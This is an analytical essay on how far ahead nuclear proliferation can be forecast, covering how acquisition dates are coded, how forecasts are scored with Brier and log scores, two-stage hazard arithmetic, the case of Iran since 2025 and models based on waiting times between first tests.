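# How Far Ahead Nuclear Proliferation Can Be Predicted, and How to Test It

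## What counts as a proliferation event and how a forecast of one is scored

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. Nine states have them now: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built several, dismantled them around 1990, and in 1991 joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons. Analysts have used statistical models, intelligence estimates and expert judgment to predict which state will be next, which they sometimes call the "Nth country problem". It is unclear how far ahead any of these methods works. So few states have ever built a bomb that there are few cases to test forecasts against, and people who argue about the record often use "proliferation" to mean different events.

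Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) distinguish horizontal proliferation, in which new states get the bomb, from vertical proliferation, in which states that already have it enlarge or improve their arsenals. Forecasts of the next nuclear state concern only horizontal proliferation. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine are still hard to classify, because they had Soviet warheads on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and agreed to transfer them to Russia. A researcher who counts only states that built a weapon leaves them out.

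### Explore, pursue, acquire

Researchers usually divide nuclear proliferation into three stages. A state explores when its government considers building a weapon, pursues when it runs a dedicated program to build one, and acquires when it has one. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a dataset with three such stages. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, compiled a chronology to help other researchers agree on the dates. He counts thirty-one states that at least explored nuclear weapons and ten that acquired deliverable ones. The number that launched a program is seventeen in the summary on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center but sixteen in the copy on the James Martin Center's website, perhaps because only one page was corrected.

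A forecaster has to predict onset, the year in which a state enters a stage, rather than the years in which it stays there. It is easy to predict that a state with a weapons program this year will have one next year, and a model that gets credit for such predictions will look much better than it is.

Jo and Gartzke (2006) date two stages, program and possession, using rules set out in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*. A program runs from the year the highest decision maker authorized it to the year the highest decision maker terminated it. For states other than the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT, such decisions are mostly secret, so they use the year nuclear activity increased noticeably. The table lists their dates beside those of the first nuclear tests.

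| State | Program starts (Jo and Gartzke) | First nuclear test | First weapon, where Jo and Gartzke do not go by a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1943 | 1949 | |
| United Kingdom | 1941 | 1952 | |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | |
| China | 1956 | 1964 | |
| Israel | 1955 | none acknowledged | 1966 |
| India | 1964, again 1972 | 1974 | 1988 |
| South Africa | 1971 | none known | 1979 |
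| Pakistan | 1972 | 1998 | 1987 |
| North Korea | 1982 | 2006 | none by 2002, when their data end |

### One program, several dates

India set off a nuclear device in 1974, but Jo and Gartzke do not count it as a nuclear-armed state until 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. They date Pakistan's acquisition to 1987, after the scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan strongly hinted that it had a weapon and eleven years before it tested one. A forecast made in 1980 that India would acquire a weapon by 1990 is therefore correct if scored by their date, but if the 1974 test counts as acquisition, it isn't a forecast, because the event had happened six years earlier.

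The possible dates for Israel are closer together, ranging from 1966 to 1969. Jo and Gartzke choose 1966, when Israel was ready to assemble all the parts. They note that Avner Cohen, who interviewed people from the program, puts the first device in 1967 and deployment in 1969. They also write in their closing summary that Israel probably assembled its first device in 1967. The three-year range matters a great deal for a model that has to name the year, but hardly at all for a forecast that covers a quarter of a century.

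Of the ten acquisitions, North Korea's is the hardest to date, with estimates spread over well more than a decade. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, traces how American assessments changed. A National Intelligence Estimate of November 1993 put the chance that North Korea already had one or two weapons at "better than even". By 2002 the CIA was telling Congress that the United States had believed since the early 1990s that North Korea had them, and no longer mentioned the odds. In Jo and Gartzke's data, which end in 2002, North Korea has a weapons program but no weapons. North Korea tested a device in 2006, but the yield was probably less than one kiloton, and Hymans concludes from this poor result that it was still a non-nuclear state afterwards.

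The dispute is between two thresholds, the first nuclear test and the accumulation of a "significant quantity" of fissile material, meaning the plutonium or enriched uranium needed for one bomb. Hymans prefers the test because it is public, hard to misrepresent, and the criterion the NPT uses. He acknowledges that the bomb design used on Hiroshima had not been tested beforehand, and that a state that has tested may not yet have an arsenal. India still needed at least a year of work after its 1998 tests. He would keep the test as the marker and add an analysis of why a given state might build weapons without testing.

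A nuclear test is a useful criterion for scoring forecasts because people can usually agree that an explosion took place. But counting only tests would exclude Israel and South Africa, a fifth of all acquisitions, and any analysis of incentives reintroduces the room for disagreement that a test rule avoids. It is probably best to choose one rule before making the forecast and also report the score under the other.

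The start of a weapons program is even harder to pin down. Jo and Gartzke list Yugoslavia's program from 1948 but code its beginning as 1953. They date Iraq's to 1973 because Iraq began negotiating for French reactors that year. If reactor purchases help to define the start of a program, a model that uses them to predict program starts is partly predicting the coding rule.

The lists differ in length as well as in dates. Jo and Gartzke count twenty-one states with programs, several more than Bleek, and they mention a longer list by Levite that also includes Canada, Egypt, Italy, Norway and Switzerland as states that tried and gave up. *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) lists five serious problems with quantitative work on the subject. The first is that start and completion dates are ambiguous, and researchers rarely check whether their findings hold up with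 different dates.

### Four questions about one state

An analyst in 1970 could have asked whether Pakistan would ever have a nuclear weapon, whether it would have one by 1990, in which year it would get one, and whether it was already working on one in secret. On Jo and Gartzke's dates, the answers are yes, yes, 1987 and no. She could easily have got some right and others wrong, and we can infer little from a record on one of these questions about accuracy on the rest.

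"Ever" is the least useful time frame, since nobody can score it. A prediction that Pakistan would one day have the bomb could come true, but it had no deadline after which it would count as false.

Putting a date on it repairs this. A cumulative-risk forecast is the probability that the event happens at least once by a given date, and when the date arrives the forecast is open to scoring whatever happened. Naming the year is much harder. If the chance of an event in any one year is $h$, and that chance stays the same from year to year, the chance that it happens within $T$ years is

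$$P(T) = 1 - (1-h)^T.$$

With $h$ at 2%, that comes to 18% over ten years and 40% over twenty-five. A forecaster may have good grounds for the 40% without being able to predict the year of the event. The formula also assumes what statisticians call stationarity, which means that the causes and rates of the event don't change over the period. This assumption is harmless over one year but a large one over twenty-five.

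The question about secret work is about the present. The 1993 American estimate answered a question of this kind, so an error in it would have been a failure of detection rather than prediction. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. An analyst who predicted in 1973 that Pakistan would start a program within five years would have been describing one that had begun the year before. Whether she deserves credit depends on the purpose of the forecast. It might have been very valuable to a government that did not know about the program, but it would not show that anyone can predict program starts.

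People often mistake estimates of a state's nuclear capability for forecasts. Sagan, in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, asks how quickly a government could develop a weapon if it chose to. Nuclear latency is the technical capacity to make a weapon without having made one. Iran is the standard example. Levite and Dalton, in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, quote the former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz calling it "a threshold state", one that may have no weapon but could build one soon if its leaders decided to. An estimate that a state is three months from a bomb doesn't include the probability that its leaders will decide to build one, which a forecaster has to estimate.

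A forecast's horizon is also different from a warning's lead time. The horizon is the time from the date the forecast is made (the forecast origin) to the end of the period it covers. A forecast made in 1970 about Pakistan in 1990 has a horizon of twenty years, whatever Pakistan does. Lead time is the time from a warning system's first correct alarm to the event. If a monitoring group had put Pakistan on a watch list in 1977 and kept it there, its lead time would be ten years by Jo and Gartzke's date for the weapon (1987) and twenty-one by the date of the test (1998).

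Lead times make a watch list look better than it is, because they exist only for states that got the bomb. States that stayed on the list for decades without building one never enter the average. A watch list of every country in the world would have very long lead times. A long lead time is therefore not evidence of a long forecasting horizon unless the false alarms are reported with it.

### Scoring a probability

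If exactly one of ten states will acquire a nuclear weapon over the next ten years, the base rate, which is how often the event happens in a defined group over a defined period, is one in ten. One forecaster uses only the base rate and gives each state a 10% probability. Another gives 40% to state A, 20% to state B and 5% to each of the other eight. A score should measure how much better the second forecast is.

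The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all $N$ forecasts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. Suppose that one of ten states, state A, gets the bomb. A forecaster who gave every state 10% scores $(0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2)/10 = 0.09$. A more ambitious forecaster who gave state A 40%, one other state 20% and the remaining eight 5% each scores $(0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 8 \times 0.05^2)/10 = 0.042$.

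The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, averaged over all forecasts. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happened has an infinite average score, however good their other forecasts are.

Skill is the share by which a forecaster's error is smaller than the baseline's:

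$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's score}}{\text{baseline's score}}.$$

The ambitious forecaster's improvement over the baseline is $1 - 0.042/0.09$, or 53%. Zero means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means worse. The next table adds the results if a different state had proliferated, and a forecaster who answers "never" for all ten.

| Forecaster | State that gets the bomb | Brier score | Skill (Brier) | Log score |
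|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 10% each | any | 0.090 | 0% | 0.33 |
| Ambitious | A (given 40%) | 0.042 | 53% | 0.15 |
| Ambitious | B (given 20%) | 0.082 | 9% | 0.25 |
| Ambitious | one of the other eight (given 5%) | 0.112 | −24% | 0.41 |
| "Never", 0% each | any | 0.100 | −11% | infinite |

Accuracy, the percentage of yes-or-no calls that turn out right, would not distinguish the forecaster who picked out state A from the one who denied that anything would happen. If any probability over 50% counts as a "yes", every forecaster in the table answers "no" ten times, because none of them ever goes over 50%. Nine of those ten answers are right, so all five rows score 90%.

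Accuracy becomes more misleading as events get rarer. Given twenty states and one event, a forecast of "never" for every state is 95% accurate. The data that Jo and Gartzke compiled on states' capacity to build weapons cover 8,278 country-years (one state in one year), and by their dates nine states had acquired a weapon by the end of the period. Answering "no" every time would be right in 99.9% of those country-years, so a model with 95% accuracy on such data would do much worse than that. A low Brier score can also mislead. When an event happens in one case in a thousand, forecasting the base rate for every case scores about 0.001, which is close to a perfect 0 but gives no information about which state or which year.

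Two further properties, calibration and discrimination, help explain where skill comes from. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the cases she gives 10% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that happen than to those that do not. The base-rate forecaster in the example is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate. Researchers often measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event got a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ambitious forecaster's AUC is 1 if A gets the bomb and 0.89 if B does. Halving all her probabilities would not change her AUC, because AUC ignores calibration. A model with an excellent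 AUC can therefore still give probabilities that are too inaccurate to act on.

### The achievable horizon

A skill score should be reported with its baseline, because skill depends heavily on which baseline is used. In Bleek's chronicle, ten states acquired a weapon, which is 32% of the thirty-one that explored the option and 59% of the seventeen that launched a program. Per country-year, over all states, the rate is about 0.1%. A forecast can easily beat that last rate just by separating states like Luxembourg from states like Pakistan. Beating the rate among states that already have programs is much harder, and closer to what a government wants to know. The baseline in the ten-state example was set to be exactly right, but a real one has to be estimated from what people knew at the forecast origin.

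In the second table, the ambitious forecaster gives the same probabilities in all three rows, yet her skill ranges from 53% to −24% depending on which single state got the bomb. Even if her probabilities are exactly right, with a 40% chance for A, 20% for B and 5% for each of the others, her expected skill is about 13%, and she will lose to the lazy forecaster four times in ten. One event therefore cannot show whether a forecaster is skilled, and proliferation events occur only roughly once or twice a decade.

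The achievable horizon is the longest horizon at which forecasts of a stated event reliably beat a stated baseline. "Reliably" means that the advantage remains after accounting for the small number of events, and does not depend on a lucky forecast for a single state. A claim that proliferation is predictable five or twenty years ahead has no definite meaning without a stated event and baseline. The achievable horizon may well differ by stage, with one for program starts and another for acquisitions.

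Most of the statistical work forecasts one year ahead, more because of how the data are arranged than because of anything about nuclear weapons. Modellers typically arrange the record as country-years, with one row for each state in each year. Singh and Way, for instance, estimate hazard models, which give the chance that a state enters a stage in a given year if it has not entered it before. Modellers usually take the predictors (a state's wealth, its rivals, its allies) from the previous year's row so that the supposed cause comes before the effect, and the result is a probability for the next year.

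By Jo and Gartzke's dates, France first tested a bomb six years after starting its program, China after eight, the United Kingdom after eleven and North Korea after twenty-four. A forecaster looking only one year ahead could have predicted all four tests and still missed the decisions that led to them.

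## Why some proliferation events are predictable further ahead than others

How far ahead an event can be predicted depends largely on how many of its causes already exist when the forecast is made, and on how long those causes last. In 1955, a forecaster who knew about France's existing weapons program could have predicted fairly easily that France would test a bomb by 1965. She only had to judge how long the work would take and whether the government would stick with it. Predicting in 1945 that France would start a weapons program by 1955 would have been much harder, because she would have had to foresee a choice that no French government had yet made.

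### Causes that last

Technical capacity changes slowly, because reactors take years to build and engineers take years to train. As Miller (2017) describes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, a civilian energy program gives a state reactors that produce plutonium as a by-product and people who understand nuclear physics. Some states also build enrichment plants to make fuel or reprocessing plants to deal with waste, and either can produce material for a bomb. An analyst can foresee much of this capacity a decade ahead, but it is a poor guide to which states will use it to build weapons. Miller finds that states with energy programs have not been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and that among states with weapons programs, those that also had energy programs have not been significantly more likely to succeed.

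Rivalries and alliances last too. In any year from 1970 to 2015, a forecaster could have correctly assumed that ten years later India and Pakistan would still be rivals and Japan would still rely on American nuclear weapons for its defense. Such assumptions help identify the states most likely to want a bomb, but they help much less in predicting when a state will start a program. India and Pakistan had been rivals for twenty-five years when Pakistan started its program in 1972, so the rivalry alone can't explain why it started then rather than in 1962.

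A state's acquisition of a bomb can be predicted further ahead once it has a weapons program, because building a bomb takes years. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans (2013) counts seventeen "dedicated" programs, meaning those that followed a clear commitment at the highest political level to produce a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, taking about seventeen years on average. Iran's program, which he dates to the mid-1980s, is one of the ten.

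The slowdown also appears if we count from Jo and Gartzke's program start dates to the first test or weapon. The first seven states took about eight years on average, and the other three took about sixteen. But South Africa took eight years, Pakistan fifteen and North Korea twenty-four, so the average for those three is nearly useless for predicting the year of a first test or weapon.

Bombs took longer to build after most of the scientific secrets were out, and Hymans blames management. Most of the early programs belonged to states whose institutions protected scientists from political interference, while most of the later ones belonged to states where a ruler could overrule scientists at will. Money doesn't explain the slowdown, since the states that succeeded had an average income per head of $3,773 when they started (in 1990 dollars), against $5,520 for those that failed. Hymans doesn't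 give most of the credit to the NPT either, because its inspections were feeble until the early 1990s.

If Hymans is right, forecasters can use his theory early, because they can observe a state's institutions before any program exists, and institutions usually change slowly. China is a difficult case for the theory. Mao Zedong's government interfered with experts as a matter of principle, yet China tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its own schedule. Hymans credits the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who put expertise above political loyalty. Hymans argues that a merely competent manager would not have finished before the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, and that China would then probably not have had a bomb by the end of that decade of turmoil. If so, one appointment decided the outcome, and nobody could have predicted that outcome from China's institutions in 1955. There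 are only seventeen programs, and Hymans studied all of them after the fact, so it is hard to know how well his theory would have predicted which ones would succeed.

### Causes that change without warning

South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons around 1990, soon after F. W. de Klerk became president. A forecaster in 1985 who extrapolated from the program's progress would have missed this. De Klerk's announcement of the dismantlement in March 1993 surprised both intelligence services and outside experts (Pelopidas 2011, *The Oracles of Proliferation*). Changes of leader are among the hardest events to forecast, and they can turn a country's nuclear policy toward weapons or away from them.

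Forecasters worry more about security shocks, though these have been followed by less proliferation than one might expect. A common fear is that one state's bomb will push its neighbors to build their own. Yet Hymans writes that fewer states were engaged in suspicious nuclear activities in 2013 than ever before, despite the Indian test of 1974, the revelation of Israel's arsenal in 1986, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and three North Korean tests. Pakistan is an obvious example of a neighbor that did react, although its program began two years before India's first test.

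Losing an ally might be a worse shock to a country than a neighbor getting the bomb. Perry World House's *East Asia's Nuclear Drift* describes Japan's reliance on the American nuclear umbrella as increasingly fragile, and debates in the region about sharing or building nuclear weapons as no longer fringe. Nobody has seen what Japan would do without the umbrella, so the historical rate of program starts is little help in predicting its response. Statisticians who model program starts look for such triggers, but they can only find those that have already occurred.

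Secrecy makes proliferation hard to predict in a different way, by hiding causes that already exist. Neither Western intelligence nor the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the NPT, knew about Iraq's large weapons program until after the 1991 Gulf War. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use a typology from the political scientist Vipin Narang, in which states hedge, hide or sprint. A hedging state is hard to forecast because it builds up its capacity openly but has not yet decided whether to make a weapon. A hiding state has decided, but it conceals both the decision and the work. A sprinting state races openly for a bomb, which leaves little time to forecast it. States also switch strategies when the risk of detection changes.

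The effect of foreign help is especially hard to predict. In 1997 Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant from Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network, and it also got his blueprints for a bomb. An analyst who discovered this in 1998 would have had good reason to raise Libya's odds of building one. But Libya gave up in 2003, and inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. In Argentina, foreign help did harm. President Juan Perón gave a secretive fusion project to Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist who wrongly claimed success, and Perón lost the support of Argentina's own scientists by backing him. Hymans concludes that well-run programs can gain a lot from foreign help, but badly run ones gain very little.

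Technology may now be changing faster than it used to. Allison and Herzog model a state's ability to hide a program and the world's ability to detect one as abstract quantities. They start concealment at 20 and detection at 50, to reflect a consensus that detectors are ahead. Concealment then improves smoothly with commercial technology such as AI, while detection improves in jumps after crises. They do not offer the model as a prediction. Its main lesson is that confidence about the balance falls as the horizon lengthens, because nobody knows the growth rates. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that emerging technologies neither help nor hinder proliferation by themselves, and Allison and Herzog read him as suggesting that states may struggle to absorb them. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because many states will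 already have people who know how to use it, but there isn't yet a case that could settle the disagreement.

### Two stages with different horizons

An example with invented rates shows how these causes combine. Suppose a state without a weapons program has a 0.5% chance each year of starting one, and a state with a program has an 8% chance each year of completing a weapon. Suppose also that a state can complete a weapon from the year after it starts its program and, for now, that no state abandons its program.

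For a state that already has a program, the compounding formula introduced earlier, $1-(1-p)^T$, gives the answer directly with $p$ at 8%. A state without one has to get through both stages before the period ends. If $p$ is the yearly chance of starting and $q$ the yearly chance of success, its chance of having a weapon within $T$ years is

$$P(T) = 1 - (1-p)^T - \frac{p}{q-p}\left[(1-p)^T-(1-q)^T\right].$$

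The first subtraction removes cases where the state never starts, and the second removes cases where it starts but has not finished.

| Horizon | No program now: starts one | No program now: gets a weapon | Program now: gets a weapon | Ratio of the two weapon columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5% | 0.4% | 34% | 93 |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 1.4% | 57% | 39 |
| 25 years | 11.8% | 6.7% | 88% | 13 |
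| 50 years | 22.2% | 17.1% | 98% | 6 |

Over ten years, a state with a program is about 39 times as likely to get a weapon as a state without one. Over twenty-five years, it is only 13 times as likely. Knowing which states have programs therefore helps less in relative terms as the period lengthens. But the gap between the two probabilities grows from 55 to 81 percentage points, so the information is still very useful for predicting whether a particular state will get a weapon.

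Watching existing programs is less useful for predicting where the next nuclear states will come from. Suppose that three states have programs and forty others could start one. Over ten years, about a quarter of the expected new nuclear states would come from the forty. Over twenty-five years, about half would, and a forecaster who watched only existing programs would miss them.

To find that half, she would have to predict which states will start programs, which is harder. About two of the forty states would start one within ten years, but nothing in the example indicates which two, and the causes that would set them apart may not exist yet.

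### When the yearly rate changes

When the yearly chance varies, the compounding formula no longer holds, and we have to multiply the yearly chances of nothing happening:

$$P(T) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_T).$$

Suppose a country's chance of starting a nuclear weapons program is 0.5% a year for ten years, then rises to 2% a year when an alliance collapses. Its chance of starting one within twenty-five years is 30%, compared with 12% if the rate had stayed constant. The ten-year forecast is the same either way, so a forecaster could have an excellent record at ten years and still be badly wrong at twenty-five. Experts who state probabilities for both periods are implicitly predicting how the rate will change.

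Compounding an average can also give a wrong forecast when no state's rate changes. The next table, again with invented rates, compares three groups of newly started programs. In the first, every program has an 8% chance of success each year. In the second, half the programs are well run and have a 15% chance each year, and half are badly run and have a 1% chance. In the third, every program has an 8% chance of success and an 8% chance of abandonment each year.

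| States with new programs | Weapon within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed at 8% a year | 8% | 57% | 88% |
| Half at 15%, half at 1% | 8% | 45% | 60% |
| 8% success, 8% abandonment | 8% | 41% | 49% |

All three match in the first year but are far apart by the twenty-fifth. In the second group, the well-run programs finish early, so those that remain are badly run, which roughly fits Hymans's account of management. His count for programs begun since 1970, three successes out of ten, is lower than any figure in the last column. Compounding a one-year probability over twenty-five years without considering how often states give up would probably be a mistake.

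### The case against prediction

Several political scientists doubt that we can estimate such rates well enough for any of this to be useful. Montgomery and Sagan object to the ambiguous dates, and also complain that quantitative studies leave out prestige and bureaucratic power and use poor substitutes for things that are hard to measure, such as the strength of the nonproliferation regime. They write that researchers often choose data and methods for convenience, and that some findings only repeat what people already believed. They use the Kargil war, which India and Pakistan fought in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, to show the danger of relying on standard datasets. They want more research on outliers like this one, and warn governments against acting hastily on statistical results.

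Another objection, from Etel Solingen, who studies the domestic politics of nuclear decisions, is that most models treat a cause as having the same effect in every period, even though a government that considered the bomb in 1955 faced a different world from one that did so after the NPT. By Hymans's count, for example, an analyst looking back in 1975 would have seen that all seven programs begun before 1970 had succeeded. If she had expected the same of later programs, she would have been wrong about most of them.

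Some of these objections matter more for explanation than for forecasting. A poor measure of the nonproliferation regime is a serious problem for researchers who want to know why states abstain, but forecasters can accept it if their forecasts turn out well. Researchers can also improve their dates and measures. Solingen's objection is harder to meet, because splitting seventeen programs by period leaves groups of seven and ten, which are too small to estimate much from.

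Solingen and Hymans also have their own theories, which might help with prediction. In Arms Control Wonk's *Forecasting Proliferation* (2011), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, reviews a two-volume collection by William Potter and Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova that features both theories prominently. Hymans looks for "oppositional nationalists", leaders who fear an enemy and take great pride in their own nation. The danger is greatest when such a leader has intense dealings with a rival and central control of a nuclear program. Solingen looks at ruling coalitions. Those that seek growth through the world economy tend not to want the bomb, while those that distrust foreign markets and institutions are more likely to want it.

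In Hymans's theories, leaders decide whether a program starts, and management determines whether it succeeds. The two theories probably have very different horizons. If a leader has a 10% chance of losing office each year (another invented rate), the chance that he is still in power is 35% after ten years and 7% after twenty-five. A twenty-five-year forecast from Hymans's leader theory is therefore mostly a forecast about people who have not taken office yet. Coalitions may well outlast individual leaders, which would give Solingen's theory a longer horizon, but a forecaster would still have to predict when one coalition will replace another.

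Krepon is not persuaded by either. He writes that every theory has exceptions and that the weight of each cause differs from case to case. The editors concede that their contributors found no definitive answer. Krepon thinks that theory is better at explaining the past than at predicting the future, and that officials learn more by tracking illicit purchases or intercepting other governments' communications.

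Krepon is probably right about the next few years. But intercepted mail reveals only what a government has already decided or is discussing, not what a government that comes to power in fifteen years will want. That far ahead, forecasters have to choose between a weak theory and a base rate. We can test which predicts better, but he doesn't propose a test.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

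A forecast of proliferation can lead people to prevent what it predicts. Miller calls the old fear that reactors would spread the bomb partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because the United States and others believed it and so watched states with energy programs closely and put restraints in place. Such programs are easy to watch because they involve regular purchases from foreign firms, visible sites and people for intelligence agencies to follow, and usually international inspections. They also give a state more to lose from sanctions. A reactor therefore makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder, which according to Miller is why energy programs so rarely lead to weapons.

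Past data are therefore hard to interpret. The states that look most dangerous tend to attract the most pressure, so a model fitted to the record reflects what happens to capable states under pressure. Its forecasts may be quite good while that pressure continues. If the United States lost interest in nonproliferation, the model would underestimate the risk of proliferation, and its past performance would not have shown this.

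Forecasters can also excuse a wrong prediction by claiming that their warning prevented the event. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveys forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War, and finds that most of the errors were too pessimistic. The warnings may have worked, or the forecasts may just have been wrong. Pelopidas favors the second explanation. He argues that experts assume the number of nuclear states will keep rising, and that they remember the states that surprised them by getting the bomb but forget the many that surprised them by not getting it. He mentions Japan, Egypt, Turkey, Indonesia, Australia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia as countries that people feared would follow North Korea and Iran. Fifteen years later, none of them is known to have a nuclear weapon.

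Each explanation is surely true of some states. A claim that a warning worked should be backed by evidence that the state was moving toward a weapon and that pressure stopped it. Without evidence of both, it is more reasonable to count the forecast as an error. If Hymans is right that most states don't much want the bomb, many of the forecasts were probably just wrong.

Acting on a warning can also backfire. In 1981 Israel bombed a half-built Iraqi reactor that Hymans does not consider a genuine proliferation threat. He believes the attack set off Iraq's secret weapons program by angering the country's scientists into working for Saddam Hussein. Jo and Gartzke date the program to 1973, so by their dating the strike was a response to a program that already existed. Iraq then spent roughly a billion dollars without producing any highly enriched uranium before the 1991 war.

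### Iran since June 2025

Iran now poses these problems on a larger scale. The Iranian outlet Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's November 2026 report, gives the early chronology. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three on 22 June. The IAEA decided at the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November.

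A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities again came under attack (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The heavy fighting wound down in April without a nuclear deal. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but have had no access to Iran's other facilities.

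The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran has declared but never let the IAEA inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). What remains of the program is much less clear. The IAEA can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or the location of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Before the first strikes, Iran had enriched about 440 kg to 60%, not far from the 90% used in a bomb. The IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, but this is not a finding that it has. Iran denies seeking a weapon.

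Suppose that in early 2025 two analysts forecast whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon by 2030. The first put the chance at 80% if nobody attacked, and the second put it at 10%. Both put it at 5% if there was an attack, which there was. If 2030 arrives and Iran has no weapon, both will have given that outcome a 95% chance after an attack, so we can't use it to judge which of them was right about an Iran left alone. Had nobody attacked, the same outcome would have been evidence against the first analyst, because the second had considered it four and a half times as likely (90% compared with 20%).

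Scoring them as if the strikes had not happened would be misleading. Suppose both had put the chance of an attack at 50%. Their overall probabilities of a weapon would have been 42.5% and 7.5%, and if no weapon appears, their Brier scores will be about 0.18 and 0.006. The second analyst would look far better only because the two disagreed about what would happen without an attack, which the strikes made impossible to check. This luck would even out over many such cases, but Iran is a single case.

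A forecaster who predicted that Iran would have a bomb by 2030 can blame the strikes for her error only if she said beforehand that her forecast assumed there would be none. Otherwise, her forecast should have accounted for the chance of an attack.

It is also too early to say that the strikes lowered the longer-term risk. Hymans warned in 2013 that bombing Iran could speed up its first weapon, because he thought the program had been held back by its best scientists' reluctance and that an attack would rally them. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from Iranian state media, reports growing calls to reconsider membership of the treaty, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader. Iran's official position is less drastic, and Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) quotes it as firmly committed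 to resuming full safeguards once conditions allow. But at the end of November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, still insisted that the IAEA could not demand inspections without condemning the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

An attack could easily lower the chance that Iran builds a weapon within two years but raise the chance that it does so within twenty. It could destroy equipment that Iran can replace, while pushing Iran into a decision to build that it had not yet made. With inspectors shut out of nearly every site, forecasters may not learn for some time which outcome to score their predictions against.

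## Statistical and machine-learning models, and the horizons they were tested at

Some statistical forecasts of proliferation use only the dates of past nuclear tests to predict how many more states will test a weapon. Most describe each state by its wealth, enemies, allies and technology, and estimate how likely it is to be in a given stage of proliferation or to enter one. The forecasts based on test dates extend decades ahead but have no published track record over that span. Researchers have tested models of individual states more often, though usually with data from the same year as the outcome or the year before.

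### Waiting times between first tests

The simplest model leaves out the differences between states. Graves and Samuelson (2020), in *Forecasting nuclear proliferation/Simulating nuclear proliferation*, treat first nuclear tests as events that occur at random times. Wikiversity's *Forecasting nuclear proliferation* explains their method and results. They count nine first tests, from the American one in July 1945 to North Korea's in October 2006. For Israel they use the Vela incident of September 1979, which many experts believe was an Israeli test. They exclude South Africa because it never tested.

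Eight states followed the United States in 74.8 years, so the average gap was 9.3 years. If new tests arrive at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of at least one within $T$ years is

$$P(T) = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

With $\lambda = 8/74.8 \approx 0.107$, that comes to 41% over five years. Excluding Israel, which Graves and Samuelson suggest as a check, lowers the figure only to 37%.

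The gaps seem to have grown longer over time, so they also fitted a model in which the logarithm of the rate changes linearly over time. The slowdown was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and they averaged the two models, weighting the constant rate at 79% and the changing one at 21%. Starting from April 2020, the averaged model gave a 40% chance of at least one new nuclear state by 2025 and a 94% chance by 2093. Its median forecast for 2093 was about sixteen nuclear states, compared with nine now.

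They also tried a mixture that allowed more complicated curves. It gave a 73% chance of a new nuclear state by 2093, and in a small share of its simulations the number of nuclear states grew out of control. The two mixtures use the same nine dates, but their forecasts differ by 21 percentage points, so the long forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve, which the data can't determine.

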